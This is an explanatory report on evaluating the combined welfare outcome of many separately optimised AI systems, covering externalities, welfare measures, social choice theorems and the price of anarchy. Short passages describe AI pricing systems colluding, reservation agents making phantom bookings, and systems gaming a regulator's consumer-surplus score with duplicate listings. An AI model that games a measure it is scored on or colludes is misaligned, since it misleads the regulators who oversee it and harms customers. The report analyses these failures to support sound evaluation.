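# Evaluating the combined outcome of many separately optimised AI systems

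## Separate objectives and a shared outcome

Evaluating the combined outcome of many AI systems means working out how everyone is affected when systems with different owners, each optimised for its owner's purpose, act in the same market, road network or public service. A shop's software sets prices to maximise profit, and the shop across the street runs similar software. A bank screens loan applicants with a model that predicts repayment. A navigation app sends each driver along the quickest road. Each owner can check whether its own system does its job, but those checks do not cover the combined outcome, which can be bad for all the owners.

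Economists have studied this problem among people and firms since the eighteenth century, but researchers began studying it in AI more recently. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact.

### The basic terms

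An *optimiser* is a system that selects actions to score as well as it can on a given measure, its *objective*, such as profit, travel time or loans repaid. Learning agents and fixed pricing scripts are both optimisers. The *combined outcome* is what all the optimisers' actions together produce for everyone affected.

An *externality* is an effect of one party's action on others that the party's own objective does not include. The economist Thomas Schelling used the word a little more widely in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), where an externality is present when "you care about my choice or my choice affects yours".

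A *Nash equilibrium* is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own action. Separate optimisers can settle at such an equilibrium, but the definition does not guarantee that the outcome is good. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. An outcome that allows no such change is Pareto efficient, and the set of all efficient outcomes is the Pareto frontier.

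### Ten systems with one action each

Suppose ten firms each own one system. Each system can take an action that is worth $3,000 a day to its owner and costs each of the other nine owners $1,000 a day.

| Other systems that act | Owner's result if its system holds back | Owner's result if its system acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −6 |

Acting is better by 3 in every row because the losses it causes all fall on others. Ten competent optimisers therefore all act. Each owner ends at 3 − 9 = −6, for a group total of −60. If none had acted, each owner would be at 0.

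The bad result is a Nash equilibrium because an owner who switches the action off alone falls from −6 to −9. Switching it off in all ten systems would be a Pareto improvement worth 6 to each owner, but no owner can make that change alone.

Schelling called this structure a multiperson prisoner's dilemma and defined *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back while everyone else carries on. Here *k* is 5. If five owners hold back, the actions of the other five leave them at −5, slightly better than −6. If only four hold back, they stay at −6 and gain nothing. Even a group of five is unstable, because any member who quits moves from −5 to −2. The owners outside the group are at 3 − 4 = −1.

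An externality does not always do this much damage. If each action reduced every other owner's payoff by only 0.2, all ten owners would still act, and each would finish with 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, which gives the highest total possible. Separate optimisation makes the total lower than it could be only when the nine losses from an action add up to more than the owner's gain of 3, which happens when each loss exceeds one third. An assessor who has found an externality therefore still has to estimate its size.

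The example also assumes that its owners are identical, they choose once, and the payoffs are known. Schelling made much the same simplifications, and warned that in some cases the total is best when a few parties keep acting.

### What "a result nobody chose" means

Schelling's own example was the hockey helmet. Players in the late 1960s skated without one, and a player told *Newsweek* that he did so "because the other guys don't". The Taipei Times (2005) recounted that in secret ballots, players almost always favour a rule that makes helmets compulsory. Each player decided only for himself, and together these decisions produced a league without helmets, which nobody had chosen.

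That suggests defining a combined outcome as a result nobody chose when it follows from the parties' actions together and no party took or arranged any of those actions to bring it about. The definition addresses whether anyone intended the result, and leaves open whether the result is bad. Three cases show why these questions need separate treatment.

The definition is easy to apply when everyone loses, as in the ten-system case. Each owner acted to gain 3 for itself, and all of them prefer 0 to −6, so no one has to weigh one owner's loss against another's gain.

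If one owner values its action at 12 instead of 3 and all ten act, that owner finishes at 12 − 9 = 3 and the others remain at −6. The owner prefers this result to nobody acting, but still did not choose it. It would have acted whatever the others did, and would rather they had stopped, because it would then have kept the full 12. Returning everyone to 0 is no longer a Pareto improvement, because this owner would lose 3. Whether the result is worse than everyone getting 0 now depends on a welfare measure, which is a rule for combining many people's outcomes into one score or ranking.

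An outcome is harder to classify when one party secretly wanted it. One of the ten owners might also run a repair business that prospers when everyone is at −6. The test is whether the owner would have done the same thing if the general damage had not followed. If its system acted for the sake of the 3, the owner merely hoped for the damage, and the result is still one nobody chose. But if the owner gave its competitors free software so that they would act too, it chose the result. Because the action looks the same either way, the evidence has to come from design records, contracts or spending that makes no sense on the stated objective, and it should date from before the harm. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that unless the intention is fixed independently of the outcome, almost any harm can afterwards pass as "unintended".

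### One designer with several objectives

Engineers use much the same vocabulary for a single system with several objectives. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) concerns one driving system for trucks that must balance safety, travel time and energy use. Each objective gets a weight, and the system maximises the weighted sum. Different weights correspond to different points on a Pareto frontier, where the truck can do better on one objective only by doing worse on another.

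Weighted sums can exclude a compromise whatever the weights. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. None beats another on both, yet no weights select (4, 4), because its weighted average is always 4 and one of the extremes always averages at least 5. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems of this type, notes that weighted sums do poorly on such dented, or non-convex, frontiers. A smoothed form of the Tchebycheff rule worked most robustly there. The basic rule picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (10, 10), it picks (4, 4).

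These difficulties face somebody who can set the trade-off. If one owner had all ten systems in the earlier example and counted every gain and loss equally, that owner would see that each action produces a gain of 3 and a loss of 9, and would stop it. With ten owners, nobody can set the trade-off across all the systems. The two complications can also occur together, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) surveys settings in which several agents each face several objectives. A utility function, which turns a list of scores into a single number, can settle the trade-offs inside each agent but not those between owners.

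An assessor can tell whether AI systems have separate objectives by asking whether an agent could pursue its objective even against the other agents or the wider system. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this test. The number of programs does not settle the question. A coding product with a planner, an executor and a reviewer fails the test because all three serve one goal. A thousand trading agents that each maximise their own profit pass, even though their objectives are worded identically. Lee and colleagues would not call pre-programmed trading algorithms a society of agents, because the algorithms lack autonomy. This report can drop that restriction, since a rigid script can harm other people just as a reasoning agent can.

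### Misaligned systems and conspiracies

A misaligned system departs from what its owner or developer intended. In the ten-system case, every system does exactly what its owner wants, so inspecting any one of them would reveal no fault. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. Hundreds of people cannot dine, even though the fully booked restaurants have empty tables. The example is imperfect because a phantom booking is arguably misconduct that a better-specified system would avoid. Hammond and colleagues make the stronger claim that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives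 can produce disastrous outcomes.

The experimental support for that claim is still thin. Großmann holds that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning it does not carry over from the parts to the whole. Großmann cites several 2026 experiments in which agents with safety training or a shared goal behaved badly as a group, but concedes that none of these experiments showed that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

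Aligning individual systems may still be worthwhile. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, accept that safer agents probably make for a safer environment, but they worry about populations in which only some agents show restraint. They give the example of a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back and lose a day's income, while ten keep fishing and return with the catch, so fewer may turn back next time.

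A conspiracy also differs in that it depends on an agreement. If the members of a cartel lost contact, each would have a reason to undercut the rest, whereas the ten owners' systems would still act even if their owners had no contact at all. Cooperation would solve the ten owners' problem, but Schelling cautioned in a footnote that people who manage to organise themselves may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly", in which case outsiders would prefer that they had failed. Pricing systems that arrive at high prices without any agreement fall between the two cases and need their own test.

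### When separate optimisation works

Separate optimisation often works well, and competitive markets are the standard example. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 of a merchant who intends only his own gain but is "led by an invisible hand" to promote an end he never had in mind. In the passage, which The Victorian Web reprints, Smith claims only that such a person "frequently" serves society better than if he had set out to do so.

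The modern version is the first theorem of welfare economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) lists the main assumptions under which market outcomes are Pareto efficient: stable preferences, no external effects on third parties, equal and open access to information, and no one-sided bargaining power.

Where externalities exist, putting a price on them can have the same effect as removing them. Peter Hammond's *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (1997) describes the "Pigou price", a charge equal to the total damage that one more unit of the externality does to everyone. In the ten-system case, this price is 9. The owners of the ordinary systems gain only 3 from the action and will not pay 9 for it, so their systems stop. The owner who gains 12 pays and acts, and the group is better off by 12 − 9 = 3. A charge of 4 would also stop the ordinary systems, but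 it would allow an action that is worth 6 to its owner and does 9 of damage.

The condition on bargaining power matters because the argument relies on buyers and sellers who take the market price as given. A seller whose system can move the price may do best by raising it. Information matters because competition rewards quality only where buyers can recognise it. If buyers cannot see a fee, the system that hides it best wins their business.

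According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strict conditions never hold in practice. Real markets still achieve much of the outcome the theorem describes, since prices carry information about what people want to those who can supply it. A failed condition is therefore a reason to look for harm and measure it, but does not prove harm. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. It applies to a market already in equilibrium, which systems that keep retraining against one another may not have reached. Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. Peter Hammond notes that a society in which slaves serve a dictator can meet it, if nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

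### From the pasture to AI agents

The best-known statement of the pessimistic case is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), by the biologist Garrett Hardin. It describes an open pasture where a herdsman who adds one animal gains nearly +1 but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share the damage. With ten herdsmen and equal shares, his net gain is about +0.9, so each herdsman adds an animal, and then another. Taken literally, these figures cancel out for the group. Ruin requires that an extra animal destroy more grazing than it is worth, which happens only when the pasture is crowded. Hardin allowed that open grazing might work for centuries while war and disease kept the herds small, and in a later text of the same title, published by Econlib, he limited the claim to an "unmanaged commons".

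Schelling generalised the idea, arguing that with many parties, the prisoner's dilemma is only one of many structures in which separate choices lead to an inefficient equilibrium. He divided these situations by what it takes to escape them. In some, people keep to the better arrangement once they expect others to, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. In others, including the ten-system case, each party would still gain by defecting, so the better arrangement needs enforcement.

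The taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues makes a similar division, sorting failures by whether the agents' objectives coincide and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two versions of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. They trained one on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Since the experimenters built in the clash, the result shows that such a failure is possible but is weak evidence of how common it would be.

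The report defines *conflict* as any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. This definition does not require hostility, and the ten systems at −6 are a clear example. *Collusion* is cooperation between AI systems where people want competition, as between sellers in a market.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where one party knows what another does not;
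- network effects, where small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group's behaviour;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable conduct;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another;
- problems of commitment and trust, which block deals that would benefit both sides;
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or capabilities that no member has;
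- multi-agent security, the new kinds of attack that networks of agents make possible.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely leave out the benefits of multi-agent systems, so their list cannot show whether a given population of systems does more harm than good. Their definition of conflict also has a gap, because it places outcomes on or off the frontier by how the agents fare. Suppose ten companies' delivery robots each block the pavement a little, and all the inconvenience falls on pedestrians who own no robot. No agent is worse off than it needs to be, so the outcome does not count as miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

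## Choosing what to count and what to compare it with

Before measuring anything, an evaluator must decide whether the pedestrians in the delivery-robot example count. The evaluator must also choose a welfare measure and a *baseline*, the alternative situation to compare the outcome with. Changing any of these choices can reverse the verdict even when the data stay the same, which is easy to check in a small market with known numbers.

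### Four firms and their customers

Four firms each sell one product, and their pricing systems all set prices at the same moment. Each potential customer buys one unit from one firm, or buys from none of them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used this set-up, a logit Bertrand market, to study language models as sellers. Firm *i* attracts this share of the potential customers:

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

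Here pᵢ is the firm's price, a = 2 is the quality of every product, and a₀ = 0 is the value of the outside option (buying from none of the four). The differentiation μ = 0.25 describes how distinct the products seem to customers, who switch more readily to save money when μ is smaller. A unit costs 1 to supply, so the firm earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

Consumer surplus is what customers gain from their purchases after subtracting what they pay. In a logit market it follows from the same sum:

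CS = μ ln[Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

The benchmarks are the Nash equilibrium price of 1.331 and the joint-monopoly price of 2.054, which gives the four firms the largest combined profit.

At a price of 1.331, each product adds exp(0.669/0.25) ≈ 14.53 to the sum and the outside option adds 1, for a total of 59.1. Each firm sells to 14.53/59.1 ≈ 0.246 of the customers and earns 0.331 × 0.246 ≈ 0.081. Consumer surplus is 0.25 × ln 59.1 ≈ 1.02. At a price of 2.054, the sum is 4.22, and the same steps give the second column below. All amounts are averages per potential customer.

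| | Nash price, 1.331 | Joint-monopoly price, 2.054 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | 1.020 | 0.360 | −65% |
| Profit of all four firms | 0.325 | 0.804 | +147% |
| Total welfare | 1.345 | 1.165 | −13% |
| Share of customers who buy | 98% | 76% | −22 points |

Customers lose 0.66, of which 0.48 becomes profit. Nobody gains the remaining 0.18, which is lost because the higher price stops 22 in every 100 potential customers from buying the product.

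The percentages depend on where surplus is set to zero. Lee notes that the log-sum formula gives consumer surplus only up to a constant, and the constant used here sets surplus to zero when customers have only the outside option. An evaluator who added 1 to each customer's surplus to account for other shopping would report the same loss of 0.66 as 33% instead of 65%. The constant does not affect absolute differences, so a careful assessment gives both absolute and percentage differences.

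### Whose results, and over what period

The narrowest scope includes only the systems' owners, which is reasonable for a software vendor who wants to know whether its clients did well. On this scope, the rise from 1.331 to 2.054 is a Pareto improvement because each firm gains 0.12, but it is no longer one if customers are included. A scope is probably too narrow if somebody inside it gains and the evaluator cannot say where the gain came from.

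Widening the scope further can change the answer again. Suppose each unit sold also harms people who neither buy nor sell, for example through noise from delivery vans. The joint-monopoly price cuts sales by 0.22 units per potential customer and total welfare by 0.18, so it is better overall if the harm exceeds about 0.82 per unit. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) similarly warn in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that an individual AI system's answers can be useful to the person asking while putting absent third parties at risk. But each extra group adds uncertain estimates, and the scope is too wide to support a verdict once the guesses about distant effects are larger than the effect under study.

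The measured loss also depends on which sellers are counted. If all the customers who leave go to a fifth shop that earns 0.50 on each of them, that shop's profit accounts for 0.11 of the missing 0.18, and an evaluator who counted only the other four shops would overstate the loss.

The result can also depend on when the trial stops, and if it still does, the trial was too short. Pricing systems, for example, may begin with a price war. Suppose they sell at cost for ten periods and then settle at the joint-monopoly price of 2.054. During the war, customers are better off than at the Nash price by 0.33 a period, or 3.3 in all. Five periods at the joint-monopoly price cancel that gain. A trial that stops after period ten would therefore show a clear benefit to customers, while one that runs to period thirty would show a large loss.

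### Four baselines

Suppose now that the AI-run market has settled at 1.80. Customers get 0.57 and firms 0.72. Is that good or bad for customers?

Whether the software has helped customers depends partly on what human managers would have charged. If they were charging 1.90 before the software arrived, customer surplus has risen by 18%, from 0.49, but it is still 44% lower than it would be at the Nash price. In that case, the systems have improved on the old prices, but the market is still far from competitive.

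A no-AI baseline suits an evaluator who wants to know what the systems changed. Experimenters use the term "global effect" for the difference between everyone using a system and nobody using it. Once the systems are in place, nobody observes the market without them, and a comparison with last year mixes their effects with those of everything else that has changed since. If similar markets without the software moved in the same way, something else may have caused the change.

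Someone deciding whether to approve one more system will more naturally compare it with today's mix of systems and people. This baseline is easy to observe, but it treats all existing damage as normal. If the four firms already charge 2.054, replacing one firm's software with another product that sets the same price has no measured effect. If every deployment passes its own review while prices rise year after year, the evaluator has probably been updating the baseline as the market changes.

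The best coordinated result is the best outcome the parties could reach by agreement, and it shows how much they lose by acting separately. It depends on which parties the evaluator includes. If only the four firms negotiate, they will agree on the joint-monopoly price of 2.054, and an evaluator who took that as the ideal would record competition as a failure. If customers can also negotiate and make payments, the firms could instead sell at cost in return for a membership fee. Total welfare would rise from 1.165 to 1.348, and any fee between 0.81 and 0.98 would leave both sides better off than at the joint-monopoly price. The fee is the weak point, because a coordinated result that relies on payments is available only if someone can collect them.

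One baseline is a central planner who sets every price to maximise a single welfare measure. If that measure is total welfare, the planner would set all prices at the cost of 1, giving customers 1.348 and the firms nothing. This is a useful upper limit. Total welfare falls only 0.2% short of it at the Nash price, but 14% short at the joint-monopoly price. However, the baseline assumes that the planner knows every cost and every customer's tastes. It also ignores rent and other fixed costs, which firms selling at cost could not pay. If a gap remains under every remedy anyone can propose, it may be due more to these assumptions than to the systems.

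### Five parties, several verdicts

The simplest welfare measure is the sum of everyone's results. The Nash price scores better on it, by 1.345 to 1.165. The sum doesn't depend on who gets what, so a routing system can improve it by making some drivers' journeys longer.

The Nash product multiplies the parties' gains over a fallback, which is what each would have if the arrangement broke down. A small gain for any one party makes the product small, so balanced results tend to score higher. The parties also need not agree on a common unit, because changing the unit for one party's gain multiplies every option's product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice of fallbacks, however, can reverse the ranking. With both fallbacks at zero, the product of consumer surplus and total profit is 0.332 at the Nash price and 0.290 at the joint-monopoly price. If the firms could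 earn 0.30 in another line of business, their gain at the Nash price would fall to 0.025, and the joint-monopoly price would have the higher product, 0.182 against 0.026.

The worst-off rule, or maximin, ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst result, then the third, and so on. Maximin protects people whose losses would be offset by others' gains in a sum, but it gives no weight to gains for anyone except the worst-off, however large.

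A change passes the Pareto test only if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. The test is attractive because it doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's losses, but it usually gives no answer. For example, cutting the price from 2.054 to 1.331 hurts the firms and reversing the cut hurts the customers, so neither change passes. The test can still identify plain waste. At a common price of 3.00, customers get 0.02 and each firm earns 0.034, and a cut to 2.054 would help them all.

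| Measure | At 1.331 | At 2.054 | Preferred price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 0.325 | 0.804 | 2.054 |
| Consumer surplus alone | 1.020 | 0.360 | 1.331 |
| Sum | 1.345 | 1.165 | 1.331 |
| Nash product, customers and firms as two blocs | 0.332 | 0.290 | 1.331 |
| Nash product, customers as one party, each firm separate | 0.00004 | 0.00059 | 2.054 |
| Worst-off rule, same five parties | 0.081 | 0.201 | 2.054 |
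| Pareto test | – | – | neither |

The two Nash-product rows use identical data. Splitting the firms into four parties multiplies their gain into the score four times, which reverses the result. If the evaluator also splits the customers, the Nash price wins again once there are at least four of them with equal surpluses. The worst-off rule goes wrong for a related reason. A firm counts as the worst-off party because its profit is smaller than all the customers' surplus combined. The rule makes sense when applied to people and how well their lives go overall, and the worst-off person may well then be a poor customer. If merging two firms on paper changes the verdict without changing prices or sales, the evaluator has probably counted the wrong units.

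Profit alone is the most misleading measure in the table. At the price of 3.00, each firm earns less than half its Nash profit, so an evaluator who looked only at profit would conclude that the market was fiercely competitive. Lee saw some simulated markets move into this price range, and so reports prices and consumer surplus alongside profit.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the evaluator could avoid choosing a measure by asking the parties to rank the possible outcomes and then combining their rankings. Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved that this cannot work in general. His theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), concerns a finite group of people and more than two alternatives. No rule for turning the individual rankings into a social one satisfies all of these conditions:

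- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties. If x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
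- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three designs for an online marketplace differ in price, delivery speed and use of personal data. From best to worst, sellers rank them A, B, C, customers B, C, A, and couriers C, A, B. With one vote per group, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Giving each design a single score cannot reproduce this result, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C.

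An evaluator who wants one score and has only rankings must therefore give up one of the conditions. Points systems violate independence. In a Borda count over four options, each voter's ranking gives the options four, three, two and one points, from first place to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three voters, one ranking the options A, B, C, D and two ranking them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. Because the first voter prefers A, they have a reason to rank B last dishonestly.

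Sometimes it makes sense to drop the domain condition. In the four-firm market, if the only issue is a common price, customers want it as low as possible and firms want it as close as possible to 2.054. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each party likes a price less the further it is from its favourite. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. This avoids Arrow's problem, but the result still depends on who gets a vote. If four firms and one consumer association vote, the middle voter is a firm and 2.054 wins. If each of a thousand customers gets a vote, the lowest price on offer wins.

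### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, got a much more definite result by considering risky choices. His aggregation theorem uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers chosen so that a person ranks gambles by their expected utility. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states it as follows. Suppose that every individual and the outside observer have such utilities, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then the observer's utility u is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

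u = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + b

Indifference alone allows negative weights. In Mongin's own version of the theorem, the weights are non-negative if the observer ranks x at least as high as y whenever everyone does. They are all positive if the observer also strictly prefers x to y whenever everyone ranks x at least as high and at least one person strictly prefers it.

A sum is a better score than a product here because averaging products can favour an option that both sides like less. Suppose a fair coin decides between the two benchmark prices, giving customers 0.69 and firms 0.565 on average, while a sure arrangement gives them 0.65 and 0.55. If both sides care only about their average result, both prefer the coin. An evaluator who scores each outcome by its Nash product and then averages the scores gets 0.311 for the coin and 0.358 for the sure arrangement, and so picks the sure arrangement. The sum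 is 1.255 for the coin and 1.20 for the sure arrangement, which matches both sides' preference.

So an evaluator who ranks risks by expected value and respects unanimous preferences between gambles is committed to a weighted sum of these utilities. Both requirements have critics. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, mentions the argument that someone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject unanimity about gambles. Another objection to respecting unanimity is that people's beliefs about facts deserve less deference than their tastes. This matters in practice because firms and customers might both welcome a new pricing system only because each wrongly expects to come out ahead.

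The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a deeper objection to Harsanyi, that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before such utilities existed, so the dispute is largely about words. Even if that is right, it does not determine the weights, and Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. The theorem can be written without visible weights only by choosing units for each person's utility that already incorporate them.

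Sen also objected that the weights could change whenever people's utilities did. Mongin responded by proving a version of the theorem in which one set of weights works for every combination of utilities, given a condition like Arrow's independence. Equal weights still require a separate assumption that people are interchangeable.

### Does richer information settle it?

Arrow's result depends on how little the evaluator knows. Sen's *On Weights and Measures* (1977) describes conditions on welfare judgements as limits on the information those judgements may use. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought comparisons of utility between people were meaningless. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not avoid this result if those strengths can't be compared between people. Once some comparison is possible, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions, according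 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

The rules we can use depend on what we can compare. A sum requires comparing people's gains and losses. The worst-off rule requires comparing how well off people are, such as whether a particular customer is worse off than a particular shareholder. Counting the people below a poverty line requires only a line that means the same for everyone. In the four-firm market, surplus and profit are both measured in money, but adding them up assumes that a dollar is worth as much to a shareholder as to a customer.

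This approach moves the dispute to the choice of weights. If customers' surplus has a weight of 1, the Nash price gives the higher total as long as profit has a weight below 0.66/0.48 ≈ 1.38. An evaluator who wants the joint-monopoly price to score higher can give profit a weight of 1.5, and neither Arrow's nor Harsanyi's result rules this out.

Some evaluators prefer to report a vector, a list with a separate result for each group or concern, without combining the results into a single score. Zhou and colleagues point out that a vector alone does not specify what to do. Somebody must still decide whose interests count and how to resolve conflicts. They hold that a single score is valid only if the things it combines are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and can legitimately be traded off against each other. Privacy often fails the last condition, since cheaper products do not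 make an unlawful leak of customers' data acceptable. If each person's result is itself a list, the evaluator must make comparisons across its dimensions as well as across people.

Still, it helps to narrow the dispute to weights. Someone who learns that the conclusion changes at a weight of 1.38 can ask whether any plausible view gives a dollar of profit that much extra weight. Most people would say no, which settles the question for them. The evaluator can therefore publish the separate results and the weight at which the conclusion changes. If that weight had been 1.02, announcing no winner would have been wiser.

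### When the systems optimise for the score

So far the score has not influenced the systems. Suppose a regulator computes consumer surplus from the prices and products listed online, and supervises markets that score well less closely. Zhou and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target, and the log-sum formula makes this easy to bring about.

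The formula counts every listing as a distinct product, so duplicate listings raise the score as if they gave customers more variety. If each of the four firms keeps its price at 2.054 but lists its one product under eighteen different names, the sum has 72 terms of about 0.806 plus 1 for the outside option, or roughly 59. The score is then 0.25 × ln 59 ≈ 1.02, the same as at the Nash price. Customers still face four products at the joint-monopoly price and still get 0.36. This could happen without any firm intending to deceive, because a system rewarded for the score could discover duplicate listings by trial and error.

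The regulator can catch this by comparing the formula's result with something the systems had no reason to manipulate. With 72 genuine products, 98% of potential customers would buy, but the sales records would show 76%. This check works only while sales volume isn't rewarded. If the regulator added sales volume to the score, the firms could inflate it by splitting each order into several smaller ones.

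## Calculating the worst-case loss from separate optimisation

Once an assessor has chosen a welfare measure and a baseline, they can sometimes calculate, before anyone deploys the systems, how much worse separate optimisation could make the outcome. The usual tool is the *price of anarchy*, which compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the best possible result. For a quantity to be minimised, such as travel time, it is the total at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. For benefits, it is the highest possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as the best possible result. A value of 2 means that total travel time, for example, is double what it needs to be, or that total benefits are half what they could be. Papers on auctions often give the inverse as a percentage, so a price of anarchy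 of 2 becomes an efficiency of 50%.

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou defined the ratio in 1999, according to *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023), which also describes the *price of stability*, a ratio that uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Suppose ten companies' purchasing agents each choose one of two data links, and the users of a link split its monthly fee equally. Link A costs $10,000 and link B costs $1,100. If all ten use A, each pays $1,000, and an agent that moved to B alone would pay $1,100, so none moves. If all ten use B, each pays $110 and no agent would save by moving. The price of anarchy is 10,000/1,100 ≈ 9.1, but the price of stability is 1. Here, a credible announcement that everyone is moving to B might get the agents to switch. If the price of stability were also 9.1, no announcement would help, because even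 the best equilibrium would cost 9.1 times the minimum.

### Two road examples

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. Two roads connect the same towns. One always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so drivers who want the quickest trip all take it, and everyone spends 60 minutes. If drivers split evenly between the roads, half would take 60 minutes and half would take 30, for an average of 45. This is the lowest possible average, because with a share x on the second road the average is 60(1 − x + x²), which is smallest at x = 1/2. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45 = 4/3.

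In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, passing through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on that road. The roads from A to End and from Start to B always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

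The city then opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. Start to A takes at most 40 minutes even with every driver on it, so going to B through A is faster than the direct 45-minute road. For the same reason, drivers at A take the shortcut to B instead of the 45-minute road to End. All 4,000 drivers now take the route Start–A–B–End, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Anyone who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes.

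Average travel time on the enlarged network is lowest when 1,750 drivers take each old route and 500 take the shortcut. The old routes then take 67.5 minutes and the shortcut route takes 45, for an average of about 64.7. The price of anarchy is 80/64.7 ≈ 1.24. An assessor measuring the shortcut's effect should instead compare 80 with the original 65. Even the best split saves an average of only 0.3 minutes over having no shortcut, and it makes the trip 2.5 minutes longer for 3,500 drivers.

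### The smoothness argument

Working out every possible road map in this way would be hopeless. A *smoothness* argument gives one bound for a whole class of cases. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, give the general form, which takes four steps:

1. Let C be the total cost at an equilibrium and C* the lowest possible total. Give each party a part to play in the arrangement that achieves C*.
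2. Work out what each party would pay if it alone switched to that part, and add up these costs to get D. Nobody gains by switching alone from an equilibrium, so C ≤ D.
3. Show that D ≤ λC* + μC for some numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1. A game is smooth if this inequality holds for every pair of outcomes, including those that are not equilibria.
4. Combine the two inequalities to get C ≤ λC* + μC. Rearranging gives C/C* ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

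All the difficulty lies in step 3. For roads with many small drivers, suppose a road takes ax + b minutes at load x, where a and b are not negative. Let x be its current load and y its load in the best arrangement. The drivers who belong on this road in the best arrangement would together face a cost of y(ax + b) if each switched to it alone. Since (y − x/2)² is never negative, xy is at most y² + x²/4, and so

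y(ax + b) ≤ y(ay + b) + ¼x(ax + b).

Adding this over all roads gives D ≤ C* + C/4. So λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/(3/4) = 4/3 on any network of such roads.

Pigou's example reaches this bound. Per driver, D is 60, which equals 45 + 60/4. In Braess's network, D is 84.4, slightly below the right-hand side of 84.7. The actual ratio of 1.24 is below the bound mainly because drivers who switched would lose time, which would raise the average from 80 minutes to 84.4.

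The bound is weaker when each party is large enough to add noticeably to the load on any road it uses. A large party that switches to a new road slows that road for itself, which discourages it from leaving a bad arrangement. *Learning in Games* (2016) gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 for this case, so the ratio is at most 2.5. An assessor who models a few large fleets as thousands of independent drivers could therefore quote a bound that is too low.

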